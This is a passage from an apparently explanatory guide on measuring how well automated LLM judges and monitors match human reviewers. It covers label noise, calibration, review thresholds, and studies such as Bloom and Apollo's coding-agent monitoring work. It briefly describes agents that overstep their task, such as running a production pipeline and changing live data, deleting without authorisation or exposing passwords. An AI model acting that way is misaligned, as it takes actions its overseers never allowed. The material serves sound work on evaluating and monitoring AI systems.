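Higher agreement does not have to mean higher accuracy. A judge that copied the single reviewer's labels exactly, including the 294 false alarms, would appear to have 100% sensitivity and precision, but its true precision would be 38%. A judge tuned on one reviewer's labels could come close to this. Omar and colleagues could check accuracy directly on one dataset, which consisted of small photographs with known contents. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average annotator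 passed their test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. That is reassuring, but people labelled those photographs with 94% accuracy, and few safety questions are as easy.

Noisy labels do limit the score an accurate judge can get. That limit depends on how the evaluators combined the labels and on whether the errors are shared, so it can't be read from the kappa between two reviewers. It is fairer to compare each reviewer in turn with the majority of the others, and then compare the judge with the same majority.

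### Combining the labels

Majority vote is the simplest rule and works well against slips. It gives every reviewer equal weight, so two careless people outvote one expert.

In adjudication, an expert decides the disputed cases. With two of the reviewers above, about 6% of outputs would go to the adjudicator, or 36 in a random sample of 600. If the adjudicator never erred, a perfect judge's apparent sensitivity would be 96%. But the adjudicator never sees the outputs on which both reviewers made the same mistake, so those errors remain. An adjudicator who sees the earlier votes may also follow them.

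The *Dawid-Skene model*, which the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979, weights reviewers by their estimated reliability. It treats the true label of each output as unknown and gives every reviewer their own sensitivity and specificity. The calculation usually starts from the vote shares and then alternates between two steps:

1. Using the current estimates of the base rate and of each reviewer's error rates, calculate the probability that each output is a failure.
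2. Using those probabilities as weights, re-estimate the base rate and each reviewer's error rates.

The analyst repeats the steps until the numbers stop changing. Suppose two reviewers call an output a failure and a third calls it clean. If all three have a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97%, and the base rate is 2%, the output has a 65% probability of being a failure. Now suppose the second step lowers the estimated specificity of the two who voted "failure" to 90%. Repeating the first step then lowers the probability to 15%, although a majority vote would still label the output a failure.

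The model needs at least three reviewers. With yes-or-no labels, three reviewers can produce eight patterns of votes, which give seven independent frequencies, just enough to estimate the base rate and two error rates for each reviewer. Two reviewers give only three independent frequencies for five unknowns. Rare failures are a problem here too, because a random sample contains too few of them to estimate each reviewer's sensitivity well.

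The basic model also assumes that reviewers err independently given the true label. If two reviewers share a misconception, the model treats their matching errors as confirmation and may rate them as the most reliable on the panel. The model also assumes that a true label exists, so it treats a reviewer with a minority view as someone who makes many errors.

Evaluators can instead keep the distribution of votes as a *soft label*, recording "two of three" rather than "failure". They can then compare it with the judge's probabilities, or with the judge's answers over repeated runs. Three votes give a very coarse estimate of how reviewers in general would divide. If they would split evenly over an output, a panel of three will still be unanimous a quarter of the time. Soft labels also preserve mistakes, so a mistyped label looks like a dissenting opinion.

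### One settled label or the full set of votes

Omar and colleagues argue that evaluators mostly use human labels to train, evaluate or judge models, which requires one target for each item. On this view, the important signal is the one that annotators share. A settled label also suits evaluation pipelines, because sensitivity and specificity are undefined until each output counts as either a failure or clean, and somebody must eventually decide whether to fix a test or delay a release.

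The argument for preserving disagreement is that a majority vote makes a two-to-one split look the same as a unanimous verdict. A judge that sides with the minority on a borderline case is then penalized as much as one that misses an obvious failure. Judges that share a minority group's views can also be at a disadvantage. Omar and colleagues simulated a large and a small group of annotators with different views. A judge that followed the large group usually passed their test, while one that followed the small group rarely passed if the large group dominated the pool. For studies of differing perspectives, they suggest testing the judge separately within each group. They also offer a version of the test that rejects a judge if it makes the labels much more uniform than people's.

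These positions conflict less if evaluators store every vote and derive a settled label for each purpose. The rule for deriving each label can then depend on how serious a mistake would be. For a dangerous fault, evaluators might count an output as a failure if any one of three reviewers does. They should remove slips before applying this rule, because otherwise, with the reviewers above, it would label about 856 clean outputs as failures alongside the 200 real ones.

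### When more than one answer is reasonable

A single reviewer may also think two labels are both defensible. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this *rating indeterminacy*. It arises when an output lacks context or the criterion is vague. Most labelling forms use *forced choice*, where the reviewer must pick one answer. In *response-set* labelling, the reviewer selects every answer that could reasonably apply.

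Forced choice can make a judge look wrong even when its assessment of an output matches the reviewers'. Suppose the reviewers think that 100 borderline comments could reasonably count as either toxic or not toxic. When they must choose one, they pick "not toxic". Judge A also rates both answers as reasonable but picks "toxic", so its measured agreement with the reviewers is 0%. Judge B rates only "not toxic" as reasonable and scores 100%. Now suppose a moderator wants to remove any comment that is toxic on some reasonable reading, and asks each judge for every reasonable answer. Judge A identifies all 100 comments and Judge B identifies none.

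Forced-choice data can't reveal this problem. Suppose 60% of reviewers answer "yes" and 40% answer "no". If each reviewer thinks only one answer is right, 60% find "yes" reasonable. But the split would be the same if 30% accepted only "yes", 10% accepted only "no", and the other 60% accepted both and divided evenly, and then 90% would find "yes" reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices don't determine response sets unless the task instructions specify how raters should choose when several answers fit.

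Guerdan and colleagues picked the best judge by each of several agreement measures on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, factual consistency and relevance. They then checked how well that judge filtered content and estimated how common a property is. In the final version of the paper, which covers nine commercial models, they report that judges chosen by standard forced-choice validation performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen using response sets. The figure was 30% in an earlier version with eight models. In that version's toxicity example, forced choice ranked Claude Sonnet 3.5 first and Mistral Small second from last, but Mistral Small was the best judge when measured against response sets.

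The 31% is the largest gap the researchers found, and it rests partly on assumptions. The datasets contained only forced-choice human ratings, so they had to assume how often a person who answered "no" would also have accepted "yes". They tried a range of values, based on how often the judges accepted both. On a task about the fluency of summaries, the estimates for three judges ran from 0.1 to 0.53, so the judges clearly differ in how they treat borderline cases, but it is less certain how far people differ from the judges. Some rankings also stayed the same, and on one of the inference tasks the standard measure picked the right judge. The models tested are now too old for the rankings to be useful in choosing a judge today, but the problem comes from the labelling form and would affect newer judges too.

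The best remedy is to specify the task fully. For a yes-or-no question, this means adding a "maybe" option and telling raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. Without that instruction, people may use "maybe" for outputs they haven't read closely. If evaluators can't specify the task fully, Guerdan and colleagues recommend collecting response sets and comparing how often people and the judge include each answer. Response sets may demand more effort from reviewers, but an evaluator with an existing forced-choice dataset can collect both kinds of label on a small part of it. In Guerdan and colleagues' experiments, 100 such items worked almost as well as collecting response sets for every item. If only forced choices are available, they advise comparing the full distributions of human and judge answers instead of counting matches with the majority.

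### Changing the pool of reviewers

The reference label also depends on whom the evaluators hire. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) analyzes MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons between answers from six models, each judged by two crowd workers and two screened experts. On the 2,885 items where the two crowd workers agreed with each other and the two experts did too, the groups gave different labels 23.6% of the time, including 9.2% where they named opposite winners. On the full dataset, the share of opposite winners ranges from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on how the analyst resolves disagreements within a pair. Results were similar in a second dataset, which compares a benchmark's creators with recruited experts. On 246 items, the two groups gave different labels 30.5% of the time and named opposite winners 8.5% of the time.

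Not all of the gap between the pools reflects expertise. Two pairs of experts would sometimes contradict each other too, and the two experts on the same MultiPref item disagreed 50.1% of the time. Because each item had only two experts, the data can't show how much larger this gap is than one between two pairs from the same pool.

Despite these differences, both pools ranked the six models in the same order. Jha warns that this was partly luck, because changing the pool moved each model's win rate by about two percentage points and most of the models were further apart than that. Resampling the items changed the position of at least one model 28% of the time. Jha estimates that this would happen 86% of the time if ten models were spread evenly over the same range. A failure rate averaged over thousands of outputs may therefore stay about the same when the reviewers change, even if many of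 the individual labels don't, but measuring a judge depends on those labels.

Jha also ran three open-weight judges on 2,500 of the comparisons. On items where a judge gave the same verdict after the two answers swapped places, all three agreed more often with the crowd than with the experts, by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points. Across all items, the differences were between 2.2 and 4.3 points, and for two of the judges the confidence interval touched zero. The effect is consistent in direction but modest, and nobody has established its cause. Presentation order had a larger effect, as swapping the answers reversed the judges' preferences on 24% to 45% of items.

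Preferring one answer to another is a different task from finding a fault, so the percentages may not carry over to safety reviews. Jha's practical advice does carry over. Anyone who reports that a judge agrees with humans should say who the humans were and keep each person's labels. Jha considered four datasets but could not use two of them for this comparison, one because the annotators' identities had been discarded and the other because only one person had rated each conversation.

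### Can the judge stand in for a reviewer?

Evaluators often report how well an automated judge agrees with people and leave readers to decide whether the agreement is high enough. Calderon and colleagues answer that question with a pass-or-fail test, the *alternative annotator test*, which requires at least three human annotators and a random sample of about 50 to 100 items.

The test leaves out one annotator at a time. For each item, the evaluator checks whether the judge or the omitted annotator agrees better with the others, then calculates the share of items that each of them won or tied. The judge beats that annotator if its share is significantly higher than the annotator's share minus an allowance, ε, for the greater cost of human labour. Calderon and colleagues set ε at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. After a correction for running several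 tests, the judge passes if it beats at least half of the annotators, which means two when there are three.

Suppose that on 100 items the judge does at least as well as one annotator on 88, and the annotator does at least as well as the judge on 95. The annotator is ahead by 0.07. If the annotator is an expert, the allowance is 0.2, and the judge wins because the gap is significantly smaller than that. If the annotator is a crowd worker, the allowance is only 0.1, and the gap is not significantly smaller. Experts get the larger allowance because they cost more, so an evaluator should accept a larger loss to avoid hiring them. This seems backwards for a safety evaluation, where expert labels are often the ones whose quality matters most.

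Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024 on ten datasets, and at least one model passed on nine of them with some form of prompting. Results varied within datasets. On images of skin lesions, for instance, every model tested passed on questions about colour but had trouble with questions about shape.

The basic version of the test doesn't work when failures are rare. At a base rate of 2%, a judge that labels everything clean would easily pass against the three reviewers used above. It would do worse than a given reviewer on the 1.5% of outputs that all three label as failures, but better on the 2.8% that only that reviewer labels as failures. Calderon and colleagues propose a modification for unbalanced labels, which evaluators of rare failures would need.

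The test also requires the same annotators to label every item, which is rare in large labelling projects. Omar and colleagues, who include all three creators of the original test, designed AltRA-Test to remove this requirement. It draws three human labels afresh for each item, regardless of who gave them. By default, the judge passes if replacing one of the three labels with its own raises disagreement by no more than 10%, after allowing for sampling error. Because alpha corrects for chance, the judge that never flags anything would not pass, given enough failures in the sample. It would lower the panel's alpha from 0.33 to about 0.15, well beyond the permitted loss of 0.07.

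Omar and colleagues tested much newer models on 20 datasets. Letting each judge use its best prompt raised the pass rate from 35% to 47%. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets. Judges could fail even when human agreement was high. On a dataset about loneliness, the annotators had an alpha of 0.90, and replacing one of them with any of the 11 judges lowered it to 0.61 or less. Very low human agreement makes the test too easy, and in simulations even random labels began to pass when human alpha fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend using the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2.

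Every test of this kind has trouble with a bias that the judge shares with the human reviewers. When Omar and colleagues simulated one such bias, their test still accepted worse judges less than 5% of the time, but they list shared bias as a limitation of any method that relies on human labels. For example, if no one on the panel knows chemistry, a judge that misses the same chemistry errors as the panel can still pass.

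## Measuring how well the judge matches human labels

Once every output in the calibration set has a reference label, evaluators can measure how well the judge's scores match the labels. The right measure depends on how evaluators will use the scores.

### Which measure answers which question

Suppose the judge in the example pipeline scores every output from 1 to 10, and the pipeline flags scores of 5 or more. The 10,000 outputs might divide up like this (the figures are hypothetical):

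| Score | Outputs | True failures | Share that are failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 8,540 | 6 | 0.07% |
| 4 | 800 | 24 | 3% |
| 5–6 | 450 | 50 | 11% |
| 7–8 | 150 | 70 | 47% |
| 9–10 | 60 | 50 | 83% |

If a fixed threshold decides what people read, evaluators need the sensitivity and specificity at that threshold. At a threshold of 5, these are 85% and 95%, as before. At 7, sensitivity would fall to 60% (120 of the 200 failures), so figures for one threshold do not apply to a pipeline that uses another.

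If reviewers will start with the highest scores and read until they run out of time, the order of the outputs matters more than the threshold. *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen clean output, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The example judge has an AUROC of 0.96, but most of its flags are still false alarms because AUROC does not depend on how rare failures are.

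AUROC needs yes-or-no labels. When reviewers instead score severity on an ordered scale, evaluators can use *Spearman's rank correlation*. They rank the outputs by the reviewers' scores and again by the judge's, then calculate the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. When failures are rare, almost all the outputs in a random sample are clean, so Spearman mostly measures whether the judge orders clean outputs the way reviewers do.

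*Mean absolute error* is the average gap between the judge's score and the reviewer's. It shows whether the judge's scores are at the right level, but a judge that gave every output a 1 would also do well if reviewers gave nearly every output a 1.

| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| How many failures does the judge catch, and how many clean outputs does it pass, at the threshold in use? | Sensitivity and specificity |
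| Do failures score higher than clean outputs? | AUROC |
| Does the judge order outputs by severity as reviewers do? | Spearman correlation |
| Are its scores at the same level as the reviewers'? | Mean absolute error |
| Do outputs with a stated 70% probability of failure fail 70% of the time? | Reliability diagram and expected calibration error |

### A perfect ranking with the wrong scores

Suppose a second judge gives every output two points more than the first (ignoring the cap at 10). The two judges rank the outputs identically, so the correlation between them is 1 and they have the same AUROC. But with the second judge, a threshold of 5 flags every output the first judge scored 3 or higher. If the first judge had given 1,000 outputs a 3, reviewers would receive 2,460 flags instead of 660, and their reading time would rise from 55 hours to 205. Precision would fall from 26% to about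 8%.

Raising the threshold to 7 would restore the original flags. If a judge instead scored everything two points too low, a threshold of 5 would catch only 120 of the 200 failures. This error is harder to notice because reviewers would see a short queue with good precision.

### Bloom

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that Anthropic released in December 2025. The tool generates many scenarios to test for one chosen behaviour. A judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears, and the headline result is the share of conversations that score 7 or more. Although this result uses a fixed threshold, the main evidence for the judge is a rank correlation.

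After settling the judge's instructions, the developers hand-labelled 40 transcripts from across the score range, covering 12 behaviours. They then compared the scores of 11 candidate judges with the human scores. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest Spearman correlation, at 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. Anthropic reports much lower correlations for GPT-5 (0.47) and GPT-OSS-120B (0.23).

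A rough 95% interval for a correlation r comes from Fisher's transformation:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

For r = 0.86, z is 1.29. With 40 items, its standard error is 1/√(40 − 3), or 0.164, so the interval for z runs from 0.97 to 1.62, which converts back to correlations from about 0.75 to 0.92. A common adjustment for rank correlations widens this slightly, to about 0.72 to 0.93. Opus 4.1 therefore clearly ranked these transcripts much as the developers did.

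The sample provides less evidence about the judge's accuracy at the threshold. Gupta and colleagues sorted the scores into low (1–3), medium (4–6) and high (7–10), and found that Opus 4.1 agreed with people most consistently at the low and high ends. They found no systematic error in the few cases where one side chose "low" and the other "high". But the headline rate depends on telling a 6 from a 7, at the edge of the medium range, where agreement was weaker. If 13 of the 40 transcripts truly belonged in the high group and the judge identified them all, the 95% interval for its sensitivity would still extend down to 77%.

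Forty transcripts across 12 behaviours give only three or four per behaviour, so this test could fail to show that a judge is reliable on sycophancy but poor on sabotage. Sampling transcripts from across the score range probably also raised the correlation, because ranking a 9 above a 2 is easier than ordering the 1s and 2s that dominate when a behaviour is rare.

Gupta and colleagues say that the Claude judges probably did well partly because the developers had refined the judge's instructions by studying those models' mistakes. GPT-5 therefore scored 0.47 with instructions tailored to another judge's weaknesses. Stronger models have since come out, so the ranking is out of date in any case.

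The researchers also had each judge score the same transcripts five times. Claude models, especially Sonnet 4, almost never changed their scores, while GPT-5's scores varied much more. Consistency matters near a threshold, where a one-point change decides whether an output counts. But it isn't evidence of accuracy, because a judge can make the same mistake every time.

In a separate test, the researchers used system prompts to give models ten unusual traits, such as flattery, and Bloom distinguished nine of the ten from the unprompted model. The tenth trait was self-promotion, and the unprompted model promoted itself about as often as the modified one. This is good evidence that Bloom can detect large differences between models, but a judge that scored every model somewhat too harshly could also pass this test.

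### Apollo's severity scores

In Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), sixteen judges scored a much larger sample, 2,904 records of AI coding sessions, for severity from 1 to 10. The researchers used a model to insert five kinds of failure, including exposed passwords and unauthorised deletions, into real sessions. They told each judge which kind of failure to score, but not what they had inserted or where. Apollo sells monitoring, so it has a commercial interest in how people choose and combine judges.

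Apollo recommends Spearman correlation for someone who wants to find the worst 50 sessions, and mean absolute error for someone who reviews everything above a fixed score. Two of its examples show why the actual scores matter when there is a fixed threshold. In one, an agent that was supposed to fix a bug also ran a full production pipeline and changed live data. The reference severity was 8, but GPT-5.5 gave it 7, Claude Opus 4.8 gave it 5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave it 2. In the other, an agent saved a website token that was public by design. The reference severity was 2, and Sonnet 4.6 also gave it 2, but GPT-5.5 gave it 7. With a threshold of 7, Sonnet 4.6 would miss the first session and GPT-5.5 would wrongly flag the second.

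Averaging scores from different models worked better than running one model several times. Opus 4.8 alone reached a Spearman correlation of 0.90, and adding GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro raised this to 0.92. The lowest mean absolute error fell from 0.90 for a single judge to 0.82 for a group of three. These gains are modest, and they are upper limits because Apollo selected the best groups on the same data it used to score them.

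Averaging repeated runs reduces a judge's random variation but not its consistent harshness or leniency. Averaging across different models can partly cancel these biases, unless the models share them. If two judges' errors have equal variance and a correlation of ρ, averaging their scores multiplies the error variance by (1 + ρ)/2. The standard deviation of the error therefore falls by 29% when the errors are uncorrelated, but by only 6% at a correlation of 0.78, the highest Apollo found between Claude models. The correlation between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 was 0.76, while the Gemini models showed no comparable pattern. A panel of three Claude judges would therefore reduce error much less than three judges with uncorrelated errors.

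The main weakness of the study is that models also produced the reference labels. Apollo used several models and several rounds of review, gave the models the details of each inserted failure, and adjusted the process until it matched the researchers' own view in 99 of 100 cases they checked. A judge could still score well by sharing the biases of that process. Errors in the reference labels would also make the judges' errors look more correlated than they are, since one wrong label counts against every judge in the same direction. Label errors would not explain why the correlation is stronger within some model families than others, so they cast less doubt on the advice to mix families than on the absolute scores.

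The pooled results also hide differences between the five kinds of failure. A single judge's Spearman correlation varied by up to about 0.15 between them. Deletions were generally the easiest to score and ignored instructions the hardest. Only 45 of the sessions had a severity of 10, so the study gives little information about the worst failures.

### Turning scores into probabilities

Some uses need the judge to give a probability of failure instead of a score. A *reliability diagram* shows whether those probabilities match actual failure rates. Evaluators group outputs by stated probability, then plot the share of each group that actually failed against the group's average stated probability. Points on the diagonal mean the stated and actual rates match, and points below it mean the judge overstates the risk.

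*Expected calibration error* (ECE) summarises the diagram as a single average gap, weighting each group by its share of the outputs:

ECE = Σ (share of outputs in group) × |stated probability − observed failure rate|

Suppose someone treats the example judge's scores as probabilities by dividing them by ten:

| Score | Share of outputs | Average score ÷ 10 | Observed failure rate | Contribution to ECE |
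|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 85.4% | 15% | 0.07% | 0.127 |
| 4 | 8.0% | 40% | 3% | 0.030 |
| 5–6 | 4.5% | 55% | 11% | 0.020 |
| 7–8 | 1.5% | 75% | 47% | 0.004 |
| 9–10 | 0.6% | 95% | 83% | 0.001 |

The ECE is 0.18, so the probabilities are wrong by 18 percentage points on average. The simplest correction replaces each score with the observed failure rate for its group, so a 5 becomes 11% and a 9 becomes 83%. This reduces the ECE to zero on these outputs by construction, so testing whether the correction works requires new outputs.

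ECE can hide serious errors when failures are rare. If the corrected judge gave its highest-scoring group a probability of 83% and the true rate were 33%, the error would add only 0.003 to the ECE, because so few outputs score 9 or 10. The choice of groups also matters. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026), a study of judges that choose between two answers, uses ten groups of equal size. With groups like these, the top tenth in the example pipeline would combine all 660 flagged outputs with 340 that scored 4. The diagram would then show a single point at about 18% instead of separate rates ranging from 3% to 83%.

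For reasons like these, Afrin and Shihab (2026) treat ECE as a secondary measure in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* and rely more on the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0). It doesn't require grouping predictions, and it penalises a judge that gives every output the same uninformative probability.

With few labels, a smooth curve can be more reliable than separate group rates. *Platt scaling* fits two numbers, a and b:

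probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × score + b))

In the example, each point above 4 multiplies the odds of failure by about 2.5, so a curve of this shape fits that range well. It gives about 33% for a score of 7 and 56% for a score of 8, while the grouped correction gives 47% for both. *Isotonic regression* is more flexible because it requires only that the probability never falls as the score rises. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) found Platt scaling the most robust default, while isotonic regression overfitted when the scores took few distinct values. Isotonic regression could also overfit on a ten-point scale if the highest scores have few labels.

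A random sample of 600 outputs would contain only about four that scored 9 or 10, so evaluators can stratify the sample by score to include more of them. The failure rate within each score group needs no reweighting, but the overall expected calibration error (ECE) does.

The same methods can move a judge's scores onto the reviewers' scale. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a jury of models scored diagnoses more strictly than an expert panel. The researchers used isotonic regression on 300 panel scores to remove the average difference. The corrected scores covered a narrower range because the correction raised them and they couldn't exceed 5. Judges also differ from one another in harshness, and *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) fits a separate correction for every judge and dataset.

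Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, compared many corrections on four judges and five datasets, using five-point scores. Their preferred method, which converts each judge score to the human score at the same percentile, reduced the median error by 31%, to 0.53 points. The median Spearman correlation with human scores stayed at 0.49. A correction that never reverses the order of two scores can fix a judge that scores two points too high, but not one that ranks outputs badly.

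Matching percentiles uses only the overall distributions of scores, so even a judge that scored at random would end up with the same distribution as the reviewers. Evaluators still need to compare scores item by item. Subasic and colleagues found that stopping after 200 labels typically left the error only 5% to 6% above the lowest error the method reached. Those labels were ordinary quality ratings, however, and rare failures would require more labels.

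### Corrections on new tasks

A correction that works on one task can fail on another. Afrin and Shihab fitted corrections on one of eight tasks, such as mathematics or summarisation, and applied them to a different one. Their main experiment covered 448 such transfers across eight small judges, and Platt scaling made the Brier score worse in 34% of them. Temperature scaling, which adjusts a single number, made the score worse 9% of the time when they fitted it to just 16 labels from the new task.

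The raw probabilities left plenty of room for improvement, because their average Brier score was 0.41, worse than the 0.25 a judge would get by always answering 50%. With four somewhat better judges, Platt corrections from another task did harm in 55% of transfers. The study took its correct answers from automatic rules, not human labels. Sixteen labels would also be too few for rare failures, because at a base rate of 2%, 72% of random samples that size would contain no failures.

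A new base rate makes the corrected probabilities wrong even if the task stays the same, just as it changes precision. If the failure rate in the example pipeline doubled to 4% and the judge scored failures and clean outputs as before, an output scoring 7 or 8 would be a failure 64% of the time instead of 47%.

Evaluators who recalibrate confidence scores also need to reset the acceptance threshold. Afrin and Shihab tested a rule that accepted answers with a confidence of at least 0.5. Recalibration pushed many scores below 0.5, so coverage fell from 74% to 37% and the average decision cost rose from 0.507 to 0.728.

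### Errors that cancel out across groups

Suppose a judge assigns a 50% probability of failure to each of 200 outputs, 100 short and 100 long. If 70 of the short outputs and 30 of the long ones are failures, the judge's probability matches the overall failure rate but is off by 20 percentage points in each group. *Multicalibration* requires probabilities to match observed rates within many groups at the same time.

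*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) applies this idea to judges that predict which of two answers a person would prefer. The researchers treat well-known biases as calibration errors within groups of comparisons, defined by which answer came first, which was longer, and whether either came from the judge's own model family. Their method, CaLLM, combines the judge's stated confidence with a numerical representation of how the two texts differ. An algorithm searches labelled comparisons for groups where the confidence is consistently wrong and corrects it, without anyone having to name the groups beforehand.

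On five datasets, CaLLM reduced the largest group error by a median of 64% for position, 60% for length and 46% for model family. Naming the groups reduced it further, by an average of 32% for length. Accuracy rose by about 4.6 percentage points on average. Accuracy can improve because CaLLM may give different probabilities to two comparisons with the same original score, which a correction based on the score alone cannot do.

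CaLLM reproduces whatever is in the human labels, so if people prefer longer answers for no good reason, the corrected judge will too. The largest dataset used safety-related prompts, but the researchers counted the more helpful answer as correct, so the results there do not show that CaLLM improves judgements of harm. They also did not test CaLLM on scoring single outputs. Its guarantees are weakest for rare groups, which is a serious limitation when all the failures are rare.

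The UK AI Security Institute notes that automated graders tend to favour models from their own family, longer outputs and particular styles. It proposes Bayesian generalised linear models, which estimate the tested model's performance and the grader's biases together. Evaluators who cannot use this method can still tabulate the grader's sensitivity and false alarms separately by tested model, output length and type of failure.

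### Comparing two judges on the same outputs

Evaluators choosing between two judges should run both on the same outputs and compare their verdicts on each one. Suppose Judge A catches 102 of 120 known failures (85%) and Judge B catches 92 of the same 120 (77%). A test that treats the two sets of verdicts as independent samples gives a p-value of about 0.10, which is weak evidence of a difference.

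Both judges caught 88 of the failures and both missed 14, so those cases cannot show which judge is better. Of the other 18, Judge A caught 14 and Judge B caught four. *McNemar's test* compares the judges on these 18 alone. If the judges were equally good, each would be equally likely to be the one that caught any given failure, and a split at least this uneven would occur only 3% of the time. Evaluators should also run the test on clean outputs, because a judge can catch more failures just by flagging more outputs.

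For Bloom, too, a paired comparison gives some evidence that Opus 4.1 matched the developers better than Sonnet 4.5 did. Both judges scored the same 40 transcripts, and their scores correlate at 0.85. A rough paired calculation from the published correlations gives a p-value between 0.03 and 0.05, even though the judges' separate 95% intervals overlap (Sonnet 4.5's runs from about 0.57 to 0.86). But Opus 4.1 was the best of 11 candidates, so its lead is probably exaggerated.

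Comparing a new judge with an old one is unfair if all the failures in the test set come from the old judge's confirmed flags. The old judge's sensitivity on that set is 100% by construction, so the new judge can only match it or look worse.

### When to measure again

A measured sensitivity applies to one judge, with one set of instructions, reading one model's outputs and compared with one group of reviewers. A change to any of these calls for a new check:

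| What changed | What to do |
|---|---|
| Judge model, version, settings or prompt | Run the old and new judges on the same retained outputs, compare them in pairs, and refit the threshold and any probabilities |
| Target model | Label a new sample of its outputs |
| Reviewer pool | Have the new reviewers label some of the old outputs blind, then recalculate the judge's results |

In Apollo's study, turning on extended reasoning raised the Spearman correlation of small judges by 0.06 to 0.09 but barely changed that of the strongest judges. A judge's measured accuracy can also change when the reviewers change, even if the judge stays the same.

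Detecting a drop in sensitivity takes many failures. Suppose the judge used to catch 85% and the evaluators want an 80% chance of noticing if it now catches only 75%, using a 5% significance level. The number of failures they need is approximately:

n = [(1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15) + 0.84 × √(0.75 × 0.25)) / (0.85 − 0.75)]² ≈ 113

The 1.96 corresponds to the significance level and the 0.84 to the 80% chance of detection. With 40 failures, the evaluators would detect the drop less than half the time. The formula treats the original 85% as exact. If that figure is an estimate from a separate sample, detecting the same drop takes about 250 failures in each sample.

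At a base rate of 2%, finding 113 failures by random sampling means labelling about 5,650 outputs, which takes roughly 470 hours at five minutes each. Counting the judge's flags can't replace this labelling, because a drop in sensitivity barely changes the count. If sensitivity fell from 85% to 75%, the example judge would flag about 640 outputs instead of 660, a difference smaller than the ordinary chance variation of about 25 either way. A rise in false alarms is much easier to see, because a fall in specificity from 95% to 94% would add 98 flags.

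Evaluators therefore need to keep a fixed set of past failures and clean outputs, and run every new version of the judge on it. Once people have labelled the set, each check takes only computing time. Scheduled checks are also worth running when nothing seems to have changed, because they can reveal updates that a provider has made to a hosted judge without notice.

Such a set becomes less useful over time. If developers keep adjusting the judge's prompt to fix its misses on the set, the set becomes tuning data, and its contents may also end up in the training data of later judges. Newer target models may also fail in ways that the old examples do not include. A judge could still catch 85% of the old failures while missing most of the new ones, and retesting on the old set would not reveal this. Evaluators can keep one part of the set unchanged for comparison over time and regularly add new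 outputs to a second part, including some that the current judge did not flag.

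## Choosing which outputs to flag for human review

A judge's scores put the outputs in order, but evaluators still have to decide how far down that order people should read. They can use one of four rules, which hold different things fixed:

| Rule | What the evaluators fix | What they let vary |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on reviewer hours | How many outputs people read | The share of failures missed |
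| Required sensitivity | The share of failures flagged | How many outputs people read |
| Least expected cost | The price of a review and of a miss | Both the workload and the misses |
| Guaranteed agreement | How often accepted verdicts match human labels | Coverage |

To see how the rules differ, suppose the example pipeline's evaluators are choosing between three thresholds, and each review takes five minutes. The false positive rate is the share of clean outputs that the judge flags, or 1 − specificity.

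| Threshold | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Flags | Precision | Misses | Reviewer hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 60% | 1% | 218 | 55% | 80 | 18 |
| Middle | 85% | 5% | 660 | 26% | 30 | 55 |
| Loose | 95% | 20% | 2,150 | 9% | 10 | 179 |

These figures are hypothetical. The pipeline has used the middle threshold so far. The other two use round numbers, so they don't exactly match cut-offs in the previous section's score table.

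### A cap on reviewer hours

With 60 reviewer hours, the middle threshold is the loosest one the team can use. With 40 hours, only the strict threshold fits, and it would leave more than half the time unused. It is better to drop the fixed threshold and have reviewers read the highest-scoring outputs until time runs out.

Reviewers can read 480 outputs in forty hours. Going by the score table, they would read all 210 outputs that scored 7 or more, then a random 270 of the 450 that scored 5 or 6. They would see about 150 of the 200 failures.

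A cap suits a team with fixed staffing. METR followed similar reasoning when it chose a 5% false positive rate for comparing its monitors. The weakness of a cap is that the workload stays the same when the failure rate changes. If failures doubled to 400 and the judge scored failures and clean outputs as before, people would still read 480 outputs, and the failures they never saw would rise from 50 to about 129.

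### A required sensitivity

For a dangerous fault, evaluators may insist on flagging at least 90% of failures, whatever the workload. Only the loose threshold flags that many. Compared with the middle threshold, it adds 1,490 outputs to the queue and catches 20 more failures, so reviewers spend about six hours finding each additional failure.

Evaluators also need enough known failures to show that a threshold meets the target. With 100 failures in the calibration set, the judge must flag at least 96 before evaluators can be 95% confident that its sensitivity is 90% or more. Flagging 95 isn't enough, because a judge whose true sensitivity was exactly 90% would flag 95 or more 5.8% of the time. With fewer than 29 known failures, evaluators can't reach 95% confidence even if the judge flags every one.

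### The least expected cost

The third rule uses the probability *p* that an output is a failure, the loss *R* from a review, the loss *M* from a miss and the reviewer's sensitivity *s*.

If nobody reviews the output, the expected cost is *pM*. If somebody does, the cost is *R* for the review plus *p*(1 − *s*)*M* for the chance that the reviewer overlooks a failure. Reviewing is cheaper when

R + p(1 − s)M < pM

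which simplifies to

p > R / (s × M)

Evaluators should flag an output when its probability of failure exceeds the cost of a review divided by the product of the cost of a miss and the reviewer's sensitivity. If a review costs $20, a miss costs $1,000 and reviewers catch every failure, the cut-off is 2%. Applying this cut-off to single outputs requires calibrated probabilities rather than raw scores.

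The same prices give a total for each threshold:

| Threshold | Cost of reviews | Cost of misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | $4,360 | $80,000 | $84,360 |
| Middle | $13,200 | $30,000 | $43,200 |
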